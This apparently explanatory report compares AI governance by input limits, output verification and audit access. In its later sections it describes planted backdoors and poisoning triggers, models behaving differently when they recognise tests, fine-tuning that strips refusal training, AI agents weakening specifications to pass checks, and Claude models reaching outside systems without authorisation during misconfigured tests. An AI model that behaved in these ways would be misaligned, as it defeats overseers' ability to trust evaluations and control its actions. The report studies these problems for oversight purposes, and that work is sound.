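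The argument also creates a problem for people who want such limits. If nobody can tell the tutor from the criminal's assistant by looking at the system's abilities, then limiting its inputs will weaken both. Leicht could reply that a decision about inputs at least lets a government weigh the benefits and harms together, whereas separate rules for scams, jobs and biological weapons make nobody responsible for doing so. This reply assumes that the government can estimate the total effect of a technology whose individual effects it cannot trace.

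Leicht's premise about outputs is also weaker for particular uses of AI than for AI as a whole. Koonin thinks governments can regulate how people use AI in hiring, lending and medicine, and notes that they have already begun to do so.

### Harm that nobody can repair

The remaining argument is about timing:

1. Some AI systems could help cause harm too large for anyone to reverse or pay for.
2. Fines and lawsuits come after the harm, and they deter only people who can pay and whom a court can reach.
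3. Once a dangerous model exists, nobody can reliably find every copy or check what each one produces.
4. So governments should control the inputs before anyone builds the model.

The threat of a lawsuit may not be enough to make a developer spend what it should on prevention. In an invented example, a developer with assets of $1 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion. But the developer cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than $10 million on prevention, even though society would gain from spending up to $1 billion.

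Sastry and colleagues argue that running one copy of a model is hard to detect because it takes relatively little compute. They add that thieves may steal weights a developer never meant to release, and that a single use can have distant effects, for example if someone designs a pathogen with a model and shares the design. They compare limits on compute to controls on nuclear material and to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which regulates the chemicals used to make such weapons. They suggest that governments could reserve limits on compute for harms that penalties after the event cannot deal with.

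The danger of irreversible harm is a reason to act early, but not necessarily to restrict inputs. Output checks can also happen early, as when a clerk approves an agent's booking before it goes through. The case for restricting inputs depends on the claim that someone will run the model where nobody checks its outputs. That is plausible once a developer has published the weights, or if thieves are likely to get them, but less so for a model that stays on well-guarded computers.

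### Who gains from a limit

Limiting an input can strengthen those who already have it. Kasy argues that whoever controls data, compute, expertise and energy decides what AI systems aim for, and that the race to build larger models has already shut out non-commercial developers. Sastry and colleagues also warn that central control over compute could let powerful companies use the state for their own ends, or help a government to suppress dissent.

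Supporters answer that they can set the limits high. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that smaller developers are automatically exempt from rules aimed at models that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the same point about their spending threshold. High limits protect a company from paperwork while it stays small, but they do less for one that wants to catch up with the leaders and nothing for a country that cannot buy the chips.

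High thresholds also miss small models that may be dangerous. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than a hundredth of the compute that GPT-4 did, and Sastry and colleagues worry that a later biological model might help someone identify a new pathogen. A government could set a lower threshold for such models, as the US did for reporting requirements in a 2023 order that has since been revoked. But a lower threshold would require more universities and small companies to comply.

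## The case for verifying outputs

Supporters of output verification argue that regulators should judge results and let producers choose their methods. Lawmakers applied this idea to builders and factories long before AI. Computer scientists add that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, so regulators can safely accept checked results from a producer they do not trust.

### Setting the result and leaving the method open

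Performance rules, which set only the required result, have a long history. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2002), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, trace them to the Babylonian Code of Hammurabi, which punished a builder whose house collapsed and killed the owner but did not specify how thick the walls had to be. In the United States, President Clinton directed federal agencies to specify performance objectives where feasible. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) notes that the Bush and Obama administrations also favoured such rules.

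One reason for their popularity is cost. A carmaker that has to meet an emissions limit can adjust the fuel mixture, make the car lighter or install a device that cleans the exhaust. It knows its cars better than any regulator does, and the cheapest method may differ from one company to the next. Suppose two factories must each cut their pollution by ten tonnes. A filter would cost either of them $100,000, but one could get the same cut by spending $40,000 to change its fuel. A rule that requires filters would cost them $200,000 in total, while a limit on pollution would cost them $140,000 and leave the air just as clean.

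Performance rules also need less revision when technology changes. A housing office that requires every date in an AI-drafted letter to match the tenancy record can keep that rule when the supplier replaces the model. It would have to revise a list of approved models, and a compute threshold would need revising once small models like o1-mini began to outperform larger ones.

There is less evidence for these advantages than their popularity suggests. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead summarise a workshop of researchers and officials from a dozen agencies. Several participants thought performance rules were probably better in the vast majority of cases, but acknowledged that hardly anyone had measured this. Some small firms would rather be told what to do than pay to find out. Participants also thought performance rules were easier to apply to smokestack emissions, which a regulator can monitor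 continuously, than to the risk of a nuclear accident, which the regulator has to predict.

### Using a producer nobody trusts

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking the answer, 83 and 97, takes one multiplication. The check works equally well whether the answer came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a rival country's AI model.

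In 1997, Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, used this difference to solve a problem in computer security. Suppose that a computer's owner wants to run a stranger's program in a part of memory where a bad program could do serious damage. A digital signature can confirm who wrote the program, but trusted people also make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. The computer could instead monitor the program as it runs, but this slows it down. Necula's method works as follows:

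1. The owner publishes a *safety policy*, a set of exact rules about what a program may do, such as which parts of memory it may read.
2. The producer writes the program, constructs a mathematical proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. The owner's computer goes through the program it received and derives a formula from it. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy.
4. A small checker confirms that each step of the attached proof is valid and that the proof establishes this formula.
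5. The computer then runs the program as often as the owner likes, without monitoring it.

A dishonest producer cannot get a harmful program accepted by attaching a valid proof about a different, harmless one, because the owner's computer derives the formula to be proved from the program it received. Necula describes any tampering as "either detected or harmless". If someone alters the program on the way, the checker will usually reject it because the proof no longer fits. If the proof still fits, the altered program also obeys the policy.

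The producer has to find the proof, which may take a long time and need human help. The checker only follows simple rules, and Necula estimates that a basic version takes a couple of pages of code. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee had already used the method for packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. These filters ran ten times faster than equivalent ones written for a standard system that checked memory use as they ran.

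Verifying outputs suits opaque AI tools because it doesn't require anyone to understand how the tool works. Leonardo de Moura created Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), he proposes to "let AI move fast, but make it prove its work". *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) extends the idea from programs to the actions of AI agents. For instance, an agent that pays bills might have to attach a certificate proving that each payment meets an agreed rule. The proposal doesn't restrict how developers build the agent.

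Some answers are hard to check without such a certificate. If an AI tool produces a staff rota, a clerk can compare it with each of the office's rules. If the tool reports that no rota can satisfy the rules, the clerk has nothing to inspect. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small logical example that amounts to these four rules for two employees:

1. Ann works or Ben works, or both do.
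2. Ann works or Ben stays at home, or both.
3. Ann stays at home or Ben works, or both.
4. Ann stays at home or Ben stays at home, or both.

The certificate has two steps. First, Ann must work, because if she stayed at home, rule 1 would require Ben to work, which would break rule 2. Second, if Ann works, rule 3 requires Ben to work too, which breaks rule 4. So no rota is possible. With two employees, the clerk could try all four combinations, but with 100 employees there are 2^100, or about 10^30, which is too many for any computer to try. A checker can still follow a certificate one step at a time, though it may be long.

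In Philipp's system, AI agents write all the code and proofs. The system accepts an answer from a *solver*, a program that searches for solutions, only if a verified checker accepts the solver's certificate. This caution seems justified, since the project found five solvers that could wrongly report that a problem had no solution. It also found defects in three existing proof checkers.

### Kinds of check

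Most AI outputs do not come with a proof, so governors have to use other checks as well. This table ranks them from strongest to weakest:

| Check | Example | What it establishes | What the governor must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recomputation** | A clerk works out a tenant's arrears again from the payment records | The answer follows from the records | The records and the clerk's method |
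| **Formal proof** | A program comes with a proof that a machine can check | The program has the stated property for every input the proof covers | The checker, and the software and hardware the program runs on |
| **Comparison with an independent source** | A lawyer looks up a cited case | The output agrees with the source | The source, and its independence from the tool |
| **Expert review** | A housing lawyer reads a letter closely | A knowledgeable person found no error | The expert's knowledge and attention |
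| **Reading for plausibility** | A clerk skims a letter | Nothing looks obviously wrong | Almost everything, including the tool |

Recomputation comes first because it makes the answer independent of the tool. But if a person has to recompute the answer, checking may take as long as doing the work without the tool. A formal proof avoids repeating the work and also covers inputs that nobody has tried. De Moura contrasts proof with testing, which can find faults quickly but leaves the results for untested inputs uncertain. Proofs used to take too much work for most software, but AI agents can now write long ones that a machine can check.

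An AI agent rewrote zlib, a widely used file-compression program, in Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, then had another AI agent test the new version with 105 million runs. That agent found no memory errors in the code the proofs covered, but it found two faults elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about, and the other was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting software that every Lean program needs.

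The checker can also be wrong. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports a flaw, since fixed, that let a forged proof pass both Lean's core checker and an independently written one. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another flaw, also fixed, outside the core checker. The company warns that anyone who accepts a proof that relies on compiled code must also trust the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. These flaws are a reason to keep checkers small and up to date, but a checked proof is still more trustworthy than an unchecked answer.

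Comparing an output with another source is useful only if the two are unlikely to share a mistake. A second chatbot that learned from many of the same web pages may repeat the first one's error. Expert review depends on people noticing the problem. De Moura gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that exposed the private communications of millions of people and survived two years of code review. Checking only whether an output seems plausible is especially weak for AI tools because they write fluently whether or not they are right. De Moura quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who described always clicking "Accept All" without reading the changes an AI tool had made, though he works more cautiously on code that matters.

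An office can use several of these checks on one letter. Software can recompute the arrears and compare the dates with the tenancy record, so the housing lawyer has time to check the legal argument.

### Checking the wrong property

Even a perfect check establishes only the property that somebody chose to check. One of Necula's example programs adds up a list of numbers. Its proof guarantees that the program reads only permitted memory and that any result it returns is a whole number. A program that always returned zero could pass the same check. This guarantee is enough for an owner who only wants to protect the computer, but not for one who needs the total. Similarly, the theorem about zlib would hold for a program that copied files unchanged instead of compressing them.

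Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what people ask for in ordinary language and what a program precisely does. Only users can say whether a formal specification matches what they meant. Lahiri suggests helping them with concrete tests, so that those who cannot read the specification can still say whether a particular result is right. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) evaluates specifications written by AI and recommends comparing them with references that people have reviewed independently.

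An AI agent whose goal is to pass the check may also try to weaken the specification. In Philipp's system, a person reviews each specification, and software then blocks the coding agents from changing it. Philipp acknowledges that this also protects specifications that are wrong.

Regulators have made similar mistakes with ordinary products. American regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open, according to The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*. The containers met this requirement, but adults also found them hard to open and often left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to require containers that adults could open easily.

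### Cars that behaved differently under test

The main objection to relying on outputs is that a producer may make them look good only when someone is checking. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) argues that performance rules can fail badly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. The medicine containers met a poorly defined goal. Early air bag tests measured performance poorly because they used dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed killed children and small adults in otherwise minor accidents.

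Volkswagen exploited weak monitoring of car emissions. American regulators tested cars on laboratory rollers, using a set driving pattern. The company's diesel cars contained software that detected the test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during testing. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 vehicles with such software, from model years 2009 to 2016. In normal driving, some emitted nitrogen oxides, which harm health, at up to 40 times the legal limit.

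Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the deception by measuring emissions on the road. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them around California. Two had met the nitrogen oxide limit in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens. The third car generally met the limit, except on hilly rural roads. In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

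In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash compare the scandal with a 1998 case against makers of truck engines. The agency claimed that those engines' computers also controlled emissions less strictly on the road than in the test. The manufacturers denied installing illegal devices but agreed to pay $83 million.

When a city tests an AI assistant before buying it, the assistant may do well on the city's sample and badly on real applications, even if nobody intended to deceive the city. The risk is greater because some AI models can recognise when they are being tested.

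### Checking outputs in use

Supporters of output verification can reply that regulators relied on a laboratory test instead of checking the cars' emissions in use. Since September 2017, the European Union has required new car models to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test. Authorities also check cars already in use. *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that about 90 cars approved under the new rules all met the limits for nitrogen oxides on the road.

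These limits are looser than the laboratory limit for diesel cars, which is 80 milligrams per kilometre. The rules first allowed 2.1 times as much on the road (168 milligrams) and later 1.43 times as much (about 114). Even so, the improvement was large, since some older diesels had emitted several grams per kilometre. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) supports this with remote measurements taken across Europe between 2013 and 2023, which show that new diesel cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides fell almost to the level of petrol cars.

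An office can govern an AI tool it cannot inspect by checking the outputs that people actually use. If a clerk properly checks every letter the tool writes before it goes out, it doesn't matter whether the tool behaved unusually well in an earlier test. If the office can check only some letters, it should choose them at random after the tool has written them, so that the tool cannot tell which ones the clerk will read.

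Checking a sample can reveal a problem without preventing most of the harm. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 letters contain a serious error, and a clerk checks a random 5 per cent and catches every error in them. The chance of finding at least one bad letter is about 1 − 0.95^30, or 79 per cent, but on average 28 or 29 of the 30 will still go out. If the clerk finds one, the office can correct later letters, much as road tests led to cleaner cars after Volkswagen had evaded emissions limits for seven years. If a single bad output could do unbearable damage, the office has to check every output before it takes effect. If it has no check strong enough to catch the error, it should not give the task to the tool.

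## The case that neither is enough without access to the system or its maker

Some auditors, computer scientists and legal scholars think that anyone who can only limit an AI system's inputs and check its outputs will never know whether it is safe. Most of them do not oppose either strategy. But they argue that a sample of outputs can miss rare or well-hidden failures, and that limiting inputs does not reveal those failures either, so someone has to examine the model itself or the company that built it.

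### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a city tries out an AI assistant on n applications and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The city can reject any p that would have made a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The borderline value follows in three steps:

1. (1 − p)^n = 0.05
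2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
3. p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small

The city can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 trials without a failure, this gives 3 in 1,000, the figure given at the start for the housing office's test. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the city would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the city would need about 470,000 trials with no second failure.

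A computer can produce 300,000 letters quickly, but somebody has to check each one. At a minute per letter, that would take a clerk 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 may be too high for a widely used product, since a chatbot that answers a billion questions a day would fail 10,000 times daily.

The bound also applies only to cases like the ones the city tried. If the city rewords 1,000 questions to make 300,000, it does not have 300,000 independent trials. It also has to start counting again when the supplier updates the model. And people who want the model to fail do not choose their questions at random. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one particular ten-digit number. If the city tried 300,000 prompts, each with a random ten-digit number, it would have about a 0.003 per cent chance of hitting the right one, while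 a criminal who knew the number could make the model misbehave every time.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Newton's laws provide such assumptions for crash tests, but no theory provides them for neural networks.

### Flaws that testing cannot find

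The secret number is a crude *backdoor*, a hidden flaw that lets someone control a model with a signal only they know. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a better backdoor can be impossible to find by testing. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank tries the model on a sample of applications and finds it accurate. But for a fee, the company secretly tells applicants how to alter their applications slightly, perhaps by changing the last digits of the amount they request, so that the model always approves them.

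The proof uses digital signatures, like those that confirm who wrote a program. Whoever holds a secret key can sign any message. Anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can feasibly forge one. In outline, the company could build the flaw like this:

1. It trains an honest loan model.
2. It adds a step that reads some unimportant details of each application and checks whether they form a valid signature for the rest.
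3. If they do not, the honest model decides.
4. If they do, the system gives the answer that the company wants.

A bank that can only submit applications and read the decisions would have to forge a signature to see any difference between this system and the honest model. The system therefore does as well as the honest model in any accuracy test the bank can run. Even if the bank obtained some doctored applications, it could not make new ones.

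The theorem assumes that the bank has only a realistic amount of computing power and that nobody can break the signature scheme. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) says the minimum requirement is that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. This is a modest assumption, since most of modern cryptography also depends on it. It is less clear how much the flaw helps the company, because ordinary models also make mistakes when someone alters an input slightly. The 2026 paper points out that Goldwasser and colleagues did not work out whether an attacker without the key could do just as well.

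An inspector who could read the whole system might notice a signature check in a loan model, which seems a good argument for access. But for two fairly simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed flaws that no feasible method can detect, even with the weights and the training data. The dishonest company follows the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure uses. To prevent this, the bank would have to supervise the training, for instance by supplying the random numbers itself and demanding proof that the company used them. This requires access to the maker rather than to the model, and it is hard to arrange when the bank is paying for the company's expertise and not just its computers.

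A backdoor is easier to deal with if the attacker does not control the training and instead slips bad examples into the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers hidden triggers that reach the model only through the labels on such examples. A defender who has full access to the model, and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, can reconstruct the trigger, because any training procedure that teaches a model to recognise it will also teach the defender's copy. Kaneko tried this on four language models and found no trigger that both worked for the attacker and eluded the defender. The defender may still have trouble getting the examples, since they do not come with the model's weights.

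### Removing a flaw without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a signature-based backdoor can survive if the bank trains the model a little more to remove it. The bank could also add random noise to each application to scramble any secret signal, but this works only if the bank knows roughly how large the signal is.

In some cases, a better method is to correct a system's errors without first finding them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see. One of their examples is a program that adds numbers but gets 15 per cent of sums wrong. Instead of asking it for 40 + 25, the user picks a random number, say 17, and asks for 40 + 17 and 25 − 17. The user then asks for the sum of the two answers, 57 + 8, which is 65, the same as 40 + 25. Someone who planted an error in "40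 + 25" cannot know which sums the user will ask for instead. By repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer, the user can make a wrong result very unlikely.

The method needs only black-box access, so a governor who cannot look inside a system can sometimes still defend against a hidden flaw. But the governor has to know that the correct answers follow a simple pattern, for example that they are close to a weighted sum of the inputs, as a credit score might be. No such formula gives the right reply to a tenant's letter, so the method does not yet help an office that uses a chatbot.

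### Models that recognise a test

Tests can also mislead when nobody has planted anything. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before. The 3/n bound assumes that the trials resemble real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a million clean trials show only how it behaves when tested. A model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which needed software written for that purpose.

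Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledges as a limitation that test recognition may be more common than the company believes. Earlier that year, in March, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR was concerned that test recognition weakened the results of *alignment* tests, which look for signs that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to do well on such tests.

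A model may also have good reason to think a real situation is a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set up the tests wrongly, so the models were online. A governor who looked only at what a model does in simulations might have seen nothing alarming, because breaking into simulated systems was the task.

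### What each level of access adds

One remedy is to let auditors see more. Casper and colleagues compare five levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Black-box** | Inputs and outputs | Run test questions and look for failures by trial and error |
| **Grey-box** | Some internal numbers, such as how likely the model thought each word was | Use those numbers to guide the search |
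| **De facto white-box** | Permission to run any analysis on the model, but not to copy it | Calculate which inputs will cause failures, study the internal processes and retrain the model |
| **White-box** | The weights | Do the same on the auditor's own computers |
| **Outside-the-box** | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Check how the developer built the model and trace faults to their source |

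An auditor with only black-box access mostly has to guess which prompts will defeat a model's safeguards. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which small change to a prompt would bring the model closest to failing, make that change, and repeat. These searches find seemingly nonsensical strings that no person would think of typing. Black-box auditors can use some of them, since prompts that researchers found using openly available models have also defeated the safeguards of GPT-4 and Claude 2.

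An auditor with access to the weights can also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further for a short period. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid that training. An auditor who can only chat with the model would see it refuse, but could not test what a thief could do with the weights.

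With black-box access, auditors cannot tell which part of a system they are testing. If a chatbot refuses to answer, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter. The difference matters if the company later sells the model without the filter.

Casper and colleagues also give an example of what looking inside a model might show. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot tells users what they want to hear, and gives different answers to conservatives and liberals. Chatting with it only gives the auditor examples. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor can try to train a classifier to identify the user's politics from that activity. If no classifier can, that is stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could check in much the same way whether a model recognizes that it is being tested.

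Some of the most useful evidence is outside the model. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. An outside review led to the discovery of the fourth of Anthropic's security incidents. The company had found three by searching about 141,000 test records, but the search missed some tests that also had internet access. Staff came across those records in August while collecting material to share with METR.

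Defenders of black-box audits do not necessarily reject any of this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Black-box access also works on any kind of model and puts fewer secrets at risk. Google went further when it lobbied the EU over its AI Act in 2021, saying there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. That may be true of source code, which tells an auditor little about what a neural network has learned, but the weights and training data could still help.

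### How much an auditor can make of it

A more serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to interpret a large network well enough to certify it. The interpretability gap that Barez and colleagues describe affects auditors as much as developers. Casper and colleagues accept that the methods are imperfect, and that researchers have thoroughly analysed only networks doing simple tasks. Deeper access therefore helps auditors find failures faster, but doesn't let them prove that none remain.

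However, much of what auditors do with deeper access does not require them to understand the model. They can already calculate a harmful prompt, fine-tune the weights and read the developer's records. If they find a failure, the finding is valid even if no one knows the cause.

Cotra thinks the talk of auditing is premature given the state of the science. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. An accountant can compare a company's stated income with its bank statements, but an AI auditor often has nothing similar to check. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence, because nobody can develop safety standards while everyone has to rely on private judgement. This is an argument for giving many people, rather than one trusted auditor,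 more access to the maker.

### Rules for the company rather than the model

Governments can also regulate how developers manage risk. A *management-based* rule requires a company to identify its risks, plan how to deal with them and follow the plan, but largely lets the company decide what the plan contains. In Coglianese and Lazer's grid, such rules suit cases where outputs are hard to assess and firms differ.

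The rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose for the biggest spenders on AI research are *entity-based*, meaning that they cover a whole company. A rule that takes effect when a company releases a model does not cover a model that the company uses privately to speed up its own research, and careless security may put all of the company's models at risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) took a company-level approach in a pilot project, assessing the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, whether or not customers could buy the same models. All four companies took part voluntarily.

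California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) uses both ideas. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and send it summaries of the risks they see in using their models internally. The Act also protects employees who report dangers, and companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

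The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. The code's safety chapter commits developers of the most capable models to write a similar plan and send regulators a report on each model's risks. In most cases they must also bring in independent evaluators, which SB 53 does not require.

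ARI, an American advocacy group, complains that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. This is a fair criticism of SB 53, since a company could comply by publishing a weak plan and sticking to it. It seems less fair to the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks, although regulators still have to decide how much is enough. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* counts three American states with laws on safety plans and proposes a federal law that would go further.

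Companies also have some freedom to decide what their plans cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin about a compliance framework that Anthropic wrote to supplement its main safety policy. Calvin says the framework contains nothing binding about the company's internal use of its models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework by saying the company needs flexibility. Internal use is one of the main things entity-based rules are meant to cover, so much of their advantage is lost if a framework has no binding terms on it.

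### What METR learned about Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments with different amounts of access, which gives some idea of how much access helps. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a whole field. Access to Anthropic's reasoning let METR find a weak argument, but the support for the conclusion came mainly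 from evidence about outputs.

In October, METR reviewed the misalignment part of Anthropic's August report, with access only to the company's internal version of the report. For METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had provided unredacted drafts and other unpublished material. In the August report, Anthropic makes a chain of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment.

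In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. That reason will weaken as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

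Even this limited access led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, since the internal report contained examples that the company had left out of the public one. An outsider with black-box access could not have learned this, because the monitoring happens inside the company.

METR got much more access for its next review, including a private version of the August report and a lot of other unpublished data from Anthropic about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

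More access did not make the evidence easy to interpret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public knows METR's main conclusions but cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

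### Whether the auditor can say no

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review but did not use it, and made no redactions. In September, Amodei had gone further and promised outside evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access", modelled on the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is not properly independent, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

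METR's public criticism of Anthropic's reports suggests that METR is more independent than Gyges acknowledges. But the point about authority is hard to rebut because, unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisor, a company that invites an evaluator in can stop inviting them.

An article in Lawfare discusses one possible solution, a self-regulatory organisation for AI. Its rules would legally bind all the most advanced developers, and a government agency would supervise it. Developers could appeal against its decisions to the agency and then to a federal court. Critics expect such a body either to fall under the industry's control or to stifle the industry. The article argues that carefully designed governance can guard against both.

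### Keeping secrets while letting people in

Companies also worry that auditors will leak their secrets, by accident or otherwise. The public has some reason to share this worry, since a leaked model may help criminals. METR (2026) reports two security incidents of its own. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information either time, but regards both incidents as near misses.

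Casper and colleagues think companies can reduce the danger to about the level they already accept from their own employees. With de facto white-box access, the weights stay on the developer's computers. Auditors can also develop their tests on a mock version of the system and send them to the company to run on the real one. If they need the weights themselves, they can work at the company's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear plants. Financial auditors already sign confidentiality agreements and face penalties if they misuse what they learn. An employee may even be the greater risk, because rivals regularly try to hire a company's AI researchers but not usually its auditors.

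These precautions do not remove every conflict. An auditor who sends enough well-chosen queries through a remote connection may be able to reconstruct parts of the model. A company therefore has grounds to refuse some requests, and somebody has to settle the dispute. Even with precautions against the auditor, publication can reveal confidential information. Anthropic said it made its November redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Rival states would find audits harder to arrange, since each would suspect the other's inspectors of spying.

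### Checking every output instead

Supporters of output verification can reply that a governor can use a system without certifying it. The bank in the example needs to know whether the right people get loans, not whether its model has a backdoor. If a loan officer independently decides every application again, a doctored application gains nothing, because the officer applies the ordinary rules to it. The bank could do this without access to the model or its maker.

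An agency that checks a tool's decisions has to check the right ones, though. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) describe a tax office that uses a model to look for fraud. Human auditors examine the returns that the model flags, and the office approves the rest without looking at them. A dishonest supplier could then sell fraudsters a way to avoid being flagged. The office should therefore also check some of the unflagged returns at random. If it checked 3,000 and found no fraud, it could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 unflagged returns were fraudulent. A tax office might reasonably accept that risk, because it can often recover the money if it discovers a fraud later.

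Checking everything becomes impractical when there are too many outputs for people to read. After discovering the fourth security incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. At a minute per record, a person would need eight million hours to read them. The company used an automated scan to pick out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access and had Claude review those. Anthropic found no other incidents as serious as the four. But nobody can fully inspect Claude either, so how far to trust the result depends on how often Claude misses what it is looking for, which somebody also has to measure.

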